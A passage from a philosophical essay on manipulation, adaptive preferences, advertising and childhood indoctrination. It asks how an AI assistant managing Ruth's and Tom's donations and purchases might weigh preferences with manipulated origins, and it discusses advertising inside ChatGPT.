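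A thorough enough manipulator can also produce satisfaction. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes Robert Kane's discussion of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The people in its community can have whatever they want, because they have been conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. The founder calls it "the freest place on earth", and on Frankfurt's view it is hard to see why he is wrong. Kane thinks the citizens' wills are not their own, because other people created their purposes. Frankfurt accepted results of this kind. He held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for the actions that come from it, since forces we did not choose have shaped all of us.

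An example from Marilyn Friedman is more awkward for the structural view, because the endorsement seems to favour the wrong desire. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) describes Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong higher-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. Friedman suggests that she may be more autonomous if she follows her dislike of washing the dishes and tries to change the higher-order desire. An assistant that asked her which desires she endorsed, and acted on her answer, would help her suppress the dislike that her upbringing had failed to remove.

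### How the desire arose

On historical views, whether a desire is someone's own depends on what caused it. Sunburns are similar, in that two burns can look exactly alike but only one caused by the sun is a sunburn.

Gerald Dworkin at first held that autonomy depends both on endorsement and on how that endorsement came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he wrote in 1976 that a person lacks autonomy if others influenced his endorsement so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". Dworkin called the missing quality procedural independence. He said that explaining it fully would require distinguishing influences that subvert people's ability to reflect from those that improve it. He gave examples of subversion, such as hypnotic suggestion, but admitted that he had no general account. Without one, the judgement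 depends largely on what "we" are prepared to think. Observers tend to find their own values in other people's true selves, so Ruth may not be prepared to think of Tom's campaigning as his own choice.

John Christman's version leaves the judgement to the person herself. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which amount to the following:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
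- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If Ruth had watched the film-makers choose a figure they knew to be false, she would surely have resisted. So if the film produced her wish to give a tenth, her own values make that wish fail the test. Tom knew all along that his friends were shaming him, so his wish passes if he went along with it and fear did not stop him from thinking. Ruth and Tom could agree on both results.

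The student is a problem for these conditions as Mele quotes them, because she would have resisted if she had known about the lie. The encyclopedia's notes give a slightly different summary of Christman, in which the test is whether a person would reject the desire if she reflected on how it arose. The student passes this test, because she dislikes how her interest arose but doesn't reject the interest. This version seems better for an assistant because it takes account of what has happened since the lie. In *Autonomy and History*, Weimer (2014) notes that historical views usually require a desire to have had proper origins, though Mikhail Valdman has proposed a different kind of history. The student's three years of study are also part of her interest's history.

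Christman's test works less well for thorough manipulation. Suppose a citizen of Walden Two reads a full account of her conditioning and heartily approves. If the conditioning damaged her ability to reflect, the second condition excludes her desires. But if it left her able to reason well and only supplied the values she reasons from, she seems to pass. We could say that those values inhibit her reflection, but we would have to explain why Ruth's and Tom's values don't inhibit theirs.

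Alfred Mele himself deals with some of these cases by asking whether the influence bypassed certain capacities, which *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists as the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. In one of Mele's later examples, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, so he deliberately made himself wholehearted about it. Sally was one of the gentlest people on earth until someone replaced her values with Chuck's overnight. They now have the same values and endorse them equally, so a structural view gives no grounds for treating them differently. Mele can say that Chuck used these capacities in acquiring his values and Sally did not.

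McKenna defends the structural side. He imagines a woman who has just come into existence as an exact copy of an ordinary adult. If she can act freely with no past, he asks, why should a bad past prevent a manipulated person with the same mind from acting freely? One reply is that having no history is different from having a history that someone overrode. This is persuasive in Sally's case, because she had values of her own to lose. In any case, McKenna is discussing whether people deserve praise or blame for what they do, and an assistant doesn't have to settle that. Someone could hold that the new Sally is to blame for a killing and still think it wrong to help her with another, simply because it is a killing.

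But Mele's test gives little reason to disregard preferences produced by everyday manipulation such as the film, because the film left Ruth's capacities working. The test is also hardest to apply to childhood, when those capacities are still forming.

### Does manipulation undermine autonomy at all?

In an influential 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argued that our obligation not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that manipulation leaves the victim able to choose and usually depends on that ability. The film-makers needed Ruth to decide to give, and she did. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation. Manipulation and deception are common in human life, she writes, and "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people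 often encourage in ways we could fairly call manipulative. Few couples would want an assistant to discount their affection because one of them was manipulative when they started dating.

Defenders of the link between manipulation and autonomy can reply that an autonomous person would accept manipulation only where it isn't wrong, as in courtship, so her consent there doesn't excuse manipulation elsewhere. They can also say that false beliefs and pressure reduce a person's ability to achieve the ends she has set for herself, which is one kind of autonomy, even if her values and reasoning are intact.

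The second reply seems right about Ruth. Her end, paying for operations, is her own, and the film did not corrupt it. Giving this much to this hospital is a means to that end, and she chose it because of false information. If the assistant disregards this wish altogether, it disregards her end as well as her mistake. It would do better to keep the end and correct the information. This approach won't help Sally, because the manipulation replaced her ends.

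### Distortion without a manipulator

The filter can also let too much through. Nobody manipulated Elster's fox, so a filter that tests only for manipulators will accept his view that the grapes are sour. Human cases can be much more serious. Martha Nussbaum wrote about women in rural India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it because they knew no other way of living.

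Nussbaum judges such preferences against a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as live in good health. Serene Khader's account applies to preferences that a person formed in bad conditions, that conflict with her basic flourishing, and that she would probably give up in better conditions. Khader doesn't conclude that people with such preferences lack autonomy. But both accounts require a view of what is good for people. Ruth and Tom would agree about clean water, but they might disagree about a woman who is content to obey her husband, or one who enters a convent after long thought. Some philosophers hold that nobody is autonomous while living under another person's command, even if she freely chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this view risks limiting autonomy to ways of life that are acceptable under a particular political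 outlook.

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, sets requirements on the options a person has, not on the option she prefers. A nun could meet these requirements if she had other good ways to live, while a woman who took the same vows because she had nowhere else to go might not. People would still have to agree on which options matter, but they could do that without agreeing on whether to become a nun.

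Colburn tries to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences without judging either their content or the options available. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He argues that a person fails to decide for herself if her preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that is necessarily hidden from her because it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. For example, the fox in Aesop's fable could not keep believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them.

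Colburn's requirement that the explanation be necessarily hidden matters because most preferences, including the wish to eat or sleep, form without our noticing. His definition also distinguishes the fox from people who adapt their preferences on purpose, which Elster called character planning. For example, someone who is always hungry may cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. Her situation is bad, but she knows why she has the preference.

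Ruth's wish also has a covert explanation if it depends on the false figure, because it could no longer depend on that figure once she knew the film-makers had lied. So one test covers both deception and adaptation, without mentioning missions or grapes. It doesn't cover Tom's guilt, because he knows where that came from.

How much weight a manipulated preference should lose is less clear. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, holds that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. This suggests that a preference with one should count for nothing, at least for her own good. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's earlier argument fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. Suppose Tom thinks he joined the climate campaign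 because of the science, but he actually joined because he was lonely and the campaigners were kind to him. If he found out, he would look for a better reason to stay, so his preference has a covert explanation. Yet it is hard to believe that campaigning adds nothing to his life in the meantime. A covert explanation therefore seems to be a reason to check a preference, but only a weak reason to ignore it.

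### The baseline problem

If the assistant discounts Ruth's wish, it needs another basis for deciding where her money should go. The obvious one is her baseline, the preferences she would have had without the influence.

Suppose she gave 4% of her income before she saw the film and gives 10% now. If nobody had made the film, she would presumably still be giving 4%. If the film-makers had made an honest film about the same hospital, she might be giving 6%. Neither case involves the lie, and we can't determine from the idea of manipulation which of them is the baseline.

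Ruth's case is fairly easy because the film was a single recent event. If the influence had lasted for twenty years, the assistant would have to guess which friends she would have made without it, what she would have read, and how both would have changed her. For a citizen of Walden Two, there may be nothing to guess at, because she had no preferences before the conditioning, and other people would have shaped her if the founder had not. The same is true of some adaptive preferences. Unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, a woman who has never known another way of living may never have had a preference about it.

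### What to do with a discounted preference

The simplest policy is to discard the preference. This may be right for a craving that nothing else in the person supports. For Ruth it would mean treating her as if she did not care about the missions, though she cared about them even before the film. Discarding also doesn't help when the influence removed a preference. If the assistant ignores the fox's claim that the grapes are sour, it still doesn't know how much he would like some.

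If the assistant compromises by giving the preference less weight, it needs a reason for the size of the cut, because the size can decide the outcome. Suppose it rates Ruth's wish to keep up her gift at 10 and her wish to keep adding to her savings at 6. Cutting the first rating by half, to 5, puts it below the second, but cutting it by 30%, to 7, leaves it above. The assistant could use probabilities to set the cut. If it is 75% sure that the film misled her, and thinks her wish to keep up the gift would rate only 4 if she knew the facts, the expected rating is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, slightly below the 6 for savings. But the 4 is an estimate of her baseline, which the assistant doesn't have.

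The assistant can't choose between a person's preferences just by which came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to return. Her earlier decision has authority because she made it for herself. If her partner manipulated her into wanting to go back, an assistant that held to that decision would seem to be on her side. But the student's later preference has authority because it rests on experience, and going back to her earlier preference to avoid the class would mean giving up a subject she loves.

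The assistant could instead tell Ruth the true figure, explain that the film-makers knew it, and ask her again how much she would like to give. Colburn's account helps explain why this could work. Once she knows about the covert influence, it can no longer explain her preference in the same way. Either the preference now rests on other reasons, or she rejects it. The assistant doesn't need her baseline, because it doesn't have to work out what she would have wanted. It also doesn't have to settle whether origins matter. Ruth may think that God can use a dishonest film to give someone a genuine calling. If she knows the facts and keeps giving a tenth for that reason, the assistant should accept her answer.

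For everyday manipulation, asking again seems the best of the four. The assistant asks about preferences that have a manipulated origin and honours those the person still endorses. But people rationalise, and Ruth may invent reasons for the gift because she would be embarrassed to have fallen for a trick. The assistant's wording also influences her. "The film exaggerated" and "the film-makers lied to you" could both be true and lead her to different answers. With adaptive preferences, information alone may change little, and the person may need a real chance to try the alternative before the assistant can rely much on her answer.

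Asking the person also fails when the manipulation has produced the values they would use to answer. If the new Sally heard the whole story, she would say she was delighted with the change. In her case, the assistant should fall back on the values she had the day before, if it knew her then. In Walden Two, it has no earlier values to fall back on, and the conditioning has shaped any answer a resident would give.

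Ruth may not reply before the transfer is due. Postponing the gift for a week is easier to undo than sending or cancelling it, so if the hospital can wait, the assistant should probably postpone it.

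## Does advertising corrupt the preferences it creates?

Much of what an assistant knows about Tom comes from what he buys. Suppose he was content with his old phone until a month of advertisements made it seem shabby. He buys the new model, and the assistant concludes that he likes new phones. If advertising corrupts the wants it creates, the assistant has learned the wrong thing about him. It would also have to doubt what it learned from a large share of his other purchases, because companies advertise most of what he buys.

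### Wants that sellers make

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that satisfying people's wants does not justify production if the producers created those wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for goods such as silk shirts or chamber pots. If the demons turned up on their own, it would be right to help him find the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

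Galbraith objected to a circular argument, in which producers say that their goods matter because people want them, when people want them because the producers advertised. He also thought that wants created by advertising can't be very urgent, since a hungry man does not need anyone to tell him that he needs food. He did not object to wants for being odd, and he thought a society could have good reason to satisfy even frivolous or immoral ones.

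Tom's contentment with his phone might be 7 out of 10 before the advertisements, 5 after them, and 7 again once he has the new model. Buying the phone gains him 2 points compared with how he felt after the advertisements, but compared with how he felt before them, he has paid for a phone and is no more content. An AI that learns from purchases starts counting after the advertisements. Galbraith's argument implies that the AI should not treat the sale as evidence that the phone made Tom better off.

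Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, replied to Galbraith in a 1961 article that *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025) reprints. He argued that very few wants are independent of what other people do and make. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, so by Galbraith's reasoning literature would be worth very little. Schools deliberately give pupils a taste for it, and even employ writers to help. Hayek also argued that no single producer can determine what people want, because each competes with many others and consumers also learn from their neighbours. But he conceded that if a producer could, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

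An AI that followed Hayek would treat a want that came from an advertisement the same way as one that came from a teacher or a friend. If Ruth first heard of Jane Austen from a publisher's poster and has since read all of Austen's novels twice, the poster is no reason to doubt that she likes them.

Hayek seems right that a want can be worth satisfying even though someone else taught it to us. Otherwise, Ruth's faith and Tom's politics would be as suspect as his desire for the phone. But the Austen example works because Ruth gained something she did not have before the poster, whereas Tom only got back to where he started. Knowing who created the want isn't enough to tell which of these happened. The assistant would also need to know whether Tom had been missing anything before the advertisements and whether he is still pleased with the phone a year later, neither of which it can learn from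 the purchase.

### Facts and associations

Some advertisements inform. Suppose an advertiser says that a fridge costs $600 and uses 150 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Tom's old fridge uses 350. At 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, the new one would save him $60 a year and pay for itself in ten years. Tom already wanted lower bills and emissions, and he learned about a way to get them from the advertisement. He can check the figures, and he might decide that ten years is too long. The advertiser could still mislead him by leaving out, say, that these fridges usually break after eight years.

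Other advertisements work by association. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth uses the example of a Coca-Cola advertisement that links the drink with youthful exuberance. Tom might see a film of friends dancing on a beach with bottles in their hands. The film makes no claim about the drink, but after enough repetitions, the sight of a bottle brings back a little of that exuberance. One hot afternoon he chooses Coca-Cola, and if anyone asks why, he says he likes the taste.

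After the misleading charity film, the assistant could tell Ruth the true figure and ask her again. In Tom's case, there is no false figure to correct. The assistant could tell him how the association arose, but he may well not care and keep drinking.

*Advertising and behavior control*, by the philosopher Robert Arrington (1982), describes a defence of associative advertising by Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School. Levitt argued that people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure. Without the fanciful associations, customers would be left with lotions and powders that change how a person smells and looks, which he thought they would enjoy less. This is plausible for perfume, because Ruth can know perfectly well that advertising makes her perfume seem glamorous and still enjoy the glamour. It is less plausible for a loan. If pictures of a happy family distract her from the interest rate,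 they make it harder for her to get what she wants from the loan.

### Does the buyer still govern herself?

Arrington defended advertisers against the charge that they violate people's autonomy. He broke autonomy down into four ideas and argued that advertising seldom violates any of them. Roger Crisp replied to each point in his 1987 paper *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*. He used "persuasive advertising" to mean advertising that does more than inform.

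Arrington held, like Frankfurt, that a desire is the buyer's own if she wants to have it. He disowned his desire for a steak sauce whose advertisement he hated, but he fully accepted most of the desires that advertising had given him. As evidence, he said that he often bought the same products again "without regret or remorse". Crisp answered that most people also have a strong wish not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that a desire produced by such manipulation conflicts with that wish. The conflict gives the buyer a complaint against the advertiser, but it doesn't follow that she would give up the product. Arrington's evidence is also less useful to an AI assistant than it was to him, because he knew that he felt no regret, while the assistant may see only that he keeps buying the same products.

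Arrington thought a desire is rational if it rests on relevant information, and that what is relevant depends on what the buyer already wants. Someone who wants to feel well dressed can reasonably take heavy advertising of a shirt as a sign that other people think it fashionable. If the shirt disappoints enough buyers, they will stop buying it and the maker will stop advertising it. Crisp's stricter condition was that nobody had induced the desire by techniques the person cannot accept.

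On free choice, Arrington said that people act compulsively when they know a good reason against something and do it anyway, like a man who buys a sports car although he knows his family will go hungry. Few customers are in that position. Crisp replied that choosing requires weighing reasons, and nobody can weigh an unconscious reason. His argument seems to count too many choices as unfree, because people often have motives they don't know about even when no advertiser is involved.

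Arrington's last test concerned control. He said that one person controls another if three conditions hold:

- He intends the other to act in a certain way.
- His intention brings the action about.
- He intends to ensure that every condition necessary for the action is in place.

Arrington argues that advertisers usually don't meet his third condition for control, because they rely on desires the buyer already has, such as the desire for youth or power. He thinks this makes them more like teachers than brainwashers. Crisp objects that the condition is too strict. He imagines an evil genius who uses mind control to make Crisp dance a jig by working through a desire Crisp already had. The genius obviously controls him but doesn't meet the condition. Crisp is right, because ordinary manipulators nearly always use existing desires, just as the film-makers used Ruth's concern for the sick.

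Aylsworth reports Richard Lippke's argument that advertising promotes not only particular products but a whole way of life in which buying things makes people happy. If so, a buyer's approval of her own desires may come from advertising too. Andrew Sneddon worried that advertising makes people less able to imagine other ways of living. Anne Cunningham objected that by Sneddon's standard almost any ideology would undermine autonomy, including Catholicism. Aylsworth suspects that this misrepresents Sneddon, since the question is whether a person adopted the ideology autonomously. Ruth and Tom should still take Cunningham's objection seriously, because Ruth would not want Tom to apply Sneddon's standard to her church, even though both might gladly apply it to shopping malls.

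Tom Beauchamp, who with two co-writers placed manipulation on a scale between persuasion and coercion, took a position between condemning all advertising and Arrington's defence of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1984 that advertising can be manipulative when it does more than inform. But his phrase "manipulative advertising" leaves room for advertising that persuades by reasons. To apply his view, we would have to look at how each advertisement works. An assistant could not give less weight to someone's wish to buy a product just because it had been advertised.

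Aylsworth thinks that some manipulative advertising is acceptable too, and compares two people who get their news from social media. Maya's sites play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told his site that he wants to read a wider range of views. The site gets him to do so by hinting that well-read people are sexually attractive, which works on a desire he isn't aware of. Aylsworth applies John Christman's test of whether a person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. Maya would have resisted, but Ricardo might not have, because the site helped him do what he had asked for.

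Most manipulative advertising still fails this test, because few people would accept a stranger's profit as a good reason for creating desires in them. But the test doesn't help with young children, who can't yet reflect in the way it requires.

### How much advertising changes what people buy

If advertising hardly affects people, an assistant has little to filter out. Some of the evidence critics once used to show large effects was poor. Arrington repeats a story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed ice-cream advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice, after which sales soared. Aylsworth points out that nobody has replicated the result, and that the researcher, James Vicary, was accused of falsifying his data.

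Michael Phillips reviewed the research in *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising* in 1997. He granted that if manipulative advertising worked as its critics say, it would probably be unethical, whether judged by its consequences, Kantian duties, autonomy or virtue. But he concluded that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power, though some of it does manipulate. His review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates personalised online advertising.

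Suppose the effect is small, and doubling the advertising for something Tom buys would raise its sales by only 1%. Then of every 1,010 purchases after the doubling, about 10 would be due to the extra advertising. An assistant that discounted all 1,010 would be wrong about nearly all of them. But such a figure compares more advertising with less, not with none. It doesn't show how people would live if nobody had ever advertised, so it would not refute Lippke.

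Advertising can also have a small effect on sales and still have a clear effect on attitudes. Rotterdam School of Management (2018) describes experiments in which advertising images automatically changed people's attitudes to brands, and people were even less able to resist when distracted. When the researchers put out bottled water as refreshments, participants drank more of the brands with the most positive associations.

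Those participants presumably would have wanted water without an advertisement. The images affected which bottle they took, which is different from creating a desire, although both can raise a company's sales by the same amount. Suppose 100 people each buy one tube of toothpaste a month, and a campaign raises one brand's sales from 20 tubes to 25. If the other brands now sell 75 tubes instead of 80, the campaign has only moved buyers between brands. If the others still sell 80, five more people have started buying toothpaste.

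An assistant can handle brand switching fairly easily. Tom still wants clean teeth, so the assistant can look for a cheaper toothpaste that works as well and ask whether he minds changing. A new desire is harder. If a campaign persuades him that his teeth are embarrassingly yellow and he starts paying for whitening, the assistant has no earlier want to serve instead. Arrington would say that Tom always wanted to look attractive and the campaign showed him one way to do it. That may be so, but almost any want would then count as a means to some older one, and the assistant would still have to decide how much whitening matters to him.

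### Advertising inside AI assistants

Until OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, people mostly saw advertisements in one place and asked for advice in another. On 21 October, OpenAI announced an expansion to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then. Only people on the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan see the advertisements.

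In January, OpenAI announced limits on advertising in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT would show a labelled advertisement below an answer when a product matched the conversation, and advertisers would have no influence on the answer. It would not show advertisements on sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users OpenAI believed to be under 18. 444's *Ami elkerülhetetlen volt* (2026) reports that personalisation is on by default but users can turn it off.

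The label and the separation deal with the most obvious danger, that someone pays for what looks like impartial advice. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. But the line between advice and advertising may become harder to see. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI has begun testing business-sponsored agents and says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

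Separating advertisements from answers also doesn't stop an assistant from inferring a user's preferences from purchases that its own advertisements prompted. Suppose Ruth's assistant shows her an advertisement for a meditation course because she has mentioned sleeping badly, and she buys the course. If the assistant treats the purchase as evidence of what she likes, it will show her more similar advertisements, and she may buy more. Each purchase will make the assistant more confident about a preference that its advertisements helped to create. This is Galbraith's circle, with one company both creating the want and measuring it. OpenAI's announcements don't establish that ChatGPT learns in this way, but any system that both advertises to users and learns their preferences would have to guard against it.

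Hayek's reply relied on competition between many producers and on the example of neighbours, and it is weaker here than it was for television. Thousands of advertisers compete inside ChatGPT, and Ruth can ask a friend or use another assistant. But one company chooses which of their messages she sees, and when, and it may know about worries she hasn't told her neighbours. The company is still a long way from being able to determine what she wants, which was the condition in Hayek's concession, but it is closer than any shirt manufacturer was.

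The company would also have a conflict of interest if its assistant applied the filter proposal. To discount the wants that manipulation created, the company would have to decide which of its own customers' advertisements are manipulative. A stricter standard would reduce what it could charge for influence.

A company that sells advertising, however, can measure influence in a way that Ruth's assistant can't. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that OpenAI is piloting tests that compare places where a campaign runs with places where it doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people in every 100,000 join a slimming programme where the advertisements run, and 900 do where they don't. Then the advertisements account for about 100 of each 1,000 sign-ups. This comparison gives a measured baseline for the group, but it doesn't identify which 100 people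 would not have joined without the advertisements. It also doesn't distinguish manipulation from useful information, because a plain list of prices could have the same effect. But an assistant could use the result to decide where it is worth asking users again.

OpenAI has cited early trials in which advertisers such as WeightWatchers won customers more cheaply, many of them new to the brand. These are OpenAI's own results, and they don't show whether the new customers already wanted to lose weight or began to want it only after seeing the advertisement.

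### What both sides would condemn

Defenders and critics of advertising agree that lying is wrong, so both can condemn a false claim about what a product does. In an essay in Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, the philosopher Tibor Machan defends merchants on the ground that each person should pursue his own rational interest, but he requires them to be honest and not to mislead or deceive. Arrington also set deception aside and defended advertisers only against the charge of control. On Machan's principle, both sides should also condemn a company that pays actors to pose as ordinary customers and praise a drink in bars.

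Machan and his opponent, Burton Leiser, disagree about whether a salesman must tell customers that they are getting poor value. Leiser thinks it is wrong not to. Machan replies that a merchant has no duty to do the customer's research for him, and that people looking for a job or going on a first date don't list their faults either. The two men can agree on every fact about a sale and still judge it differently, because they disagree about what strangers owe each other.

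They also disagree about association, and even about hidden messages. Arrington thought subliminal advertising need not violate anyone's autonomy, as long as the desires it awakened did not conflict with the person's conscious ones. He would have condemned a technique that drove everyone to spend their food money on private jets, but Crisp objected to the hidden method itself.

People seem more likely to agree about advertising to children, since even Aylsworth's permissive test does not cover young children. But Vaidya notes that people's objections sometimes seem to depend on how harmful the product is. Ruth and Tom would both complain about a cartoon that sells sugary cereal to six-year-olds. If the same cartoon advertised a Bible club, or a club for young climate campaigners, probably only one of them would complain.

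## When does upbringing become manipulation?

When Ruth was eight, she put a tenth of her pocket money into a box for the missions every Sunday. At the same age, Tom put a tenth of his into a jar for the rainforest. Neither had come up with the idea alone. Their parents praised them when they gave, looked disappointed when they forgot, and told them stories about people who had given up everything. The gifts that the assistant now manages began with this upbringing, years before either saw a fundraising film.

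Ruth thinks Tom's parents recruited him before he could think for himself, and Tom thinks the same about hers. If both are right, the filter proposal requires the assistant to discount what each of them cares about most. Even if both are wrong, we still need to know what makes an upbringing manipulative, because some clearly are.

### Why childhood strains every account

The usual accounts of manipulation suit adults better than small children. On a literal reading of the bypassing account, parents manipulate a two-year-old whenever they teach her to say thank you, because she can't yet reason much about why she should. On the hidden-influence account, they manipulate her by setting an example, since she doesn't know that she is copying them and could not easily find out. The pressure account has a similar problem. A friend's disappointment puts little pressure on an adult, but a mother's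 disappointment may be the worst thing that happens to a four-year-old all week, and the child can't go and live with somebody else.

If nearly all upbringing is manipulation, nearly everyone's values come from manipulation, and the word no longer helps an assistant decide which preferences to doubt.

The trickery account handles upbringing better, because parents can lie to a child as they can to anyone. But parents also instil many feelings, such as guilt, awe and fear, and whether those are faulty depends on whose view of the world is right.

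We also can't settle the question by asking the child once she has grown up. Ruth is grateful for her upbringing, but she judges it by standards she learned from it. If a hospital had swapped the two babies, each would probably now be grateful for the other's upbringing.

Parents can't defend everything they teach a child by saying that something has to shape her, so it may as well be them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door. Parents have a better case than Jones, because they usually act for the child's sake, and a child whom nobody deliberately taught anything would be neglected rather than free. Still, although they can't avoid telling her something about death, for example, that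 doesn't entitle them to tell her anything they like.

### The paradox of self-creation

The philosopher Galen Strawson has an argument about moral responsibility that shows why choosing one's values is not enough to make them one's own. Applied to Ruth, it goes as follows.

1. Ruth's values are her own only if she chose them.
2. She could choose them only on the basis of values she already had.
3. Those earlier values must have been her own too, so she must have chosen them on the basis of values that were earlier still.
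4. She would therefore need to have made infinitely many choices, and she has only been alive for forty years.

Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, finds a related problem in the idea of authenticity. An authentic choice has to express an authentic self, but a person has an authentic self only to the extent that her own authentic choices made her who she is. Adults who already have some authentic self can build on it, but a baby has none. Once children can choose their friends and role models, they do so with preferences that came from their upbringing. Inborn temperament can't provide the starting point either, because nobody chooses it.

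Mortimer gives the example of Hana, a teenager whose parents and community have always controlled her. She feels that her deepest values are not really hers, and she wonders whether to go abroad or to college to become her own person. But she would have to decide using the values she distrusts. Another character, Kai, rebels by leaving his conservative home to live openly as a gay man, then realises that he also inherited the categories in which he now understands himself. So if Ruth had left her church at eighteen, the assistant could not have taken that as proof that her new values were more authentic than the old ones.

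Philosophers have proposed several solutions. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes a puzzle: new values seem either to follow from a person's old ones, in which case she hasn't really changed, or not to follow from them, in which case she didn't change herself. Callard's solution is that a person can act for the sake of values she is still acquiring. Someone might take a music class because she dimly senses that there is more in a symphony than she can hear, and her choice makes full sense only in light of the listener she becomes. This describes adults and older children well. It could explain how Ruth made her faith her own at twenty, but not how she acquired it at three.

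Mortimer's solution is that the self includes other people. If a child's parents are part of who she is, she can act authentically by relying on them, even when she mostly copies them. Hana's family is too controlling to support her authenticity in this way, but a social worker who becomes her friend can help her make an authentic decision to leave. On this view, Ruth's and Tom's early values would both be authentic if their parents were loving and trustworthy. But it is hard to tell a controlling family from a close one. Hana's feeling that her values were imposed on her is a good sign that something is wrong, but a more thoroughly controlling family might have prevented that feeling.

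In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Noggle compares a person to a state. A foreign army can conquer a state, but a usurper can also seize power from inside it, as an addiction or a desire implanted by hypnosis might do in a person. The comparison suggests how a toddler differs from an adult victim of manipulation. A usurper displaces a rightful ruler, but a toddler has no settled goals and values to displace, so giving her her first values is more like founding the state. This would explain why replacing the gentle Sally's values overnight seems so much worse than giving a child values to begin with.

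But foundings can also be bad. The conditioned citizens of *Walden Two* had no earlier values either, and few people would say this makes their conditioning acceptable. At most, the comparison shows that we should not object to an upbringing just because the child didn't choose it, so we have to look at what the adults did.

### Four tests for indoctrination

People who think adults have manipulated a child usually call it indoctrination, and opposing sides accuse each other of it. *Liberal Education's Antidote to Indoctrination*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes critics who accuse classical charter schools of indoctrinating pupils with "Christian nationalism", and opponents of homeschooling who accuse families of indoctrinating children by keeping them out of public schools. It also describes the opposite complaint, that public schools alienate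 children from their parents. Hyslop-Margison, in *Is Indoctrination a Necessary Evil of Education?*, reports that some scholars consider the debate a pseudo-argument because we cannot distinguish indoctrinated beliefs from authentic ones. Other philosophers have proposed tests based on the teacher's method, the content of the lesson, the teacher's intention or the outcome for the child.

If we define indoctrinators by their methods, they are people who use propaganda, censorship or drill to make children accept answers without considering the alternatives. But good teachers also use some of these methods. Children learn their times tables by repetition, and they learn to stop at the kerb because an adult orders them to, long before they understand traffic.

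Under a content test, whether teaching is indoctrination depends on which beliefs the teacher passes on. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) describes the view that teaching children to believe any ideology is indoctrination. One reason for this view is that schools should make children curious, open-minded and sensitive to evidence, and ideologies consist partly of rigid beliefs. The article's list of ideologies includes Christianity, Islam, Humanism and Liberal Democracy. By this test, Ruth's parents would count as indoctrinating her, as would Tom's if their environmentalism amounted to a world view, and so would any school that taught its pupils to believe in democracy.

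John White has long defended a test of indoctrination based on intention. In 1967 he proposed that indoctrinators try to make a belief unshakeable, and more recently that they try to prevent reflection on it. If Ruth's and Tom's parents welcomed their children's questions, then by this test neither couple indoctrinated their child. Like other tests of intention, it is less informative about the child. A father may sincerely invite questions while his daughter never asks any because she sees how unhappy they make him.

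Michael Hand (2018) argues in *Moral education and indoctrination* that teaching is indoctrination if it results in beliefs that the child holds on some basis other than evidence and argument, whatever the teacher intended. He reasons that no teacher can prove one answer to a question that is open to reasonable disagreement, so getting a child to believe that answer requires "some form of manipulation or psychological pressure". This is bad for the child because evidence will do little to change a belief it did not produce.

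Hand's test allows both Tom's and Ruth's parents to have taught them generosity, because parents can give a sound argument for helping people in need. Hand thinks teachers can justify this basic moral standard, along with not stealing or lying. Tom's parents could also show him good evidence that the planet is warming. But they could not prove that a decent person gives a tenth of his income to a climate campaign, and Ruth's parents could not prove that God wants her to support missions. The test therefore counts the teaching that directed their generosity to these causes as indoctrination if it succeeded by means other than evidence and argument.

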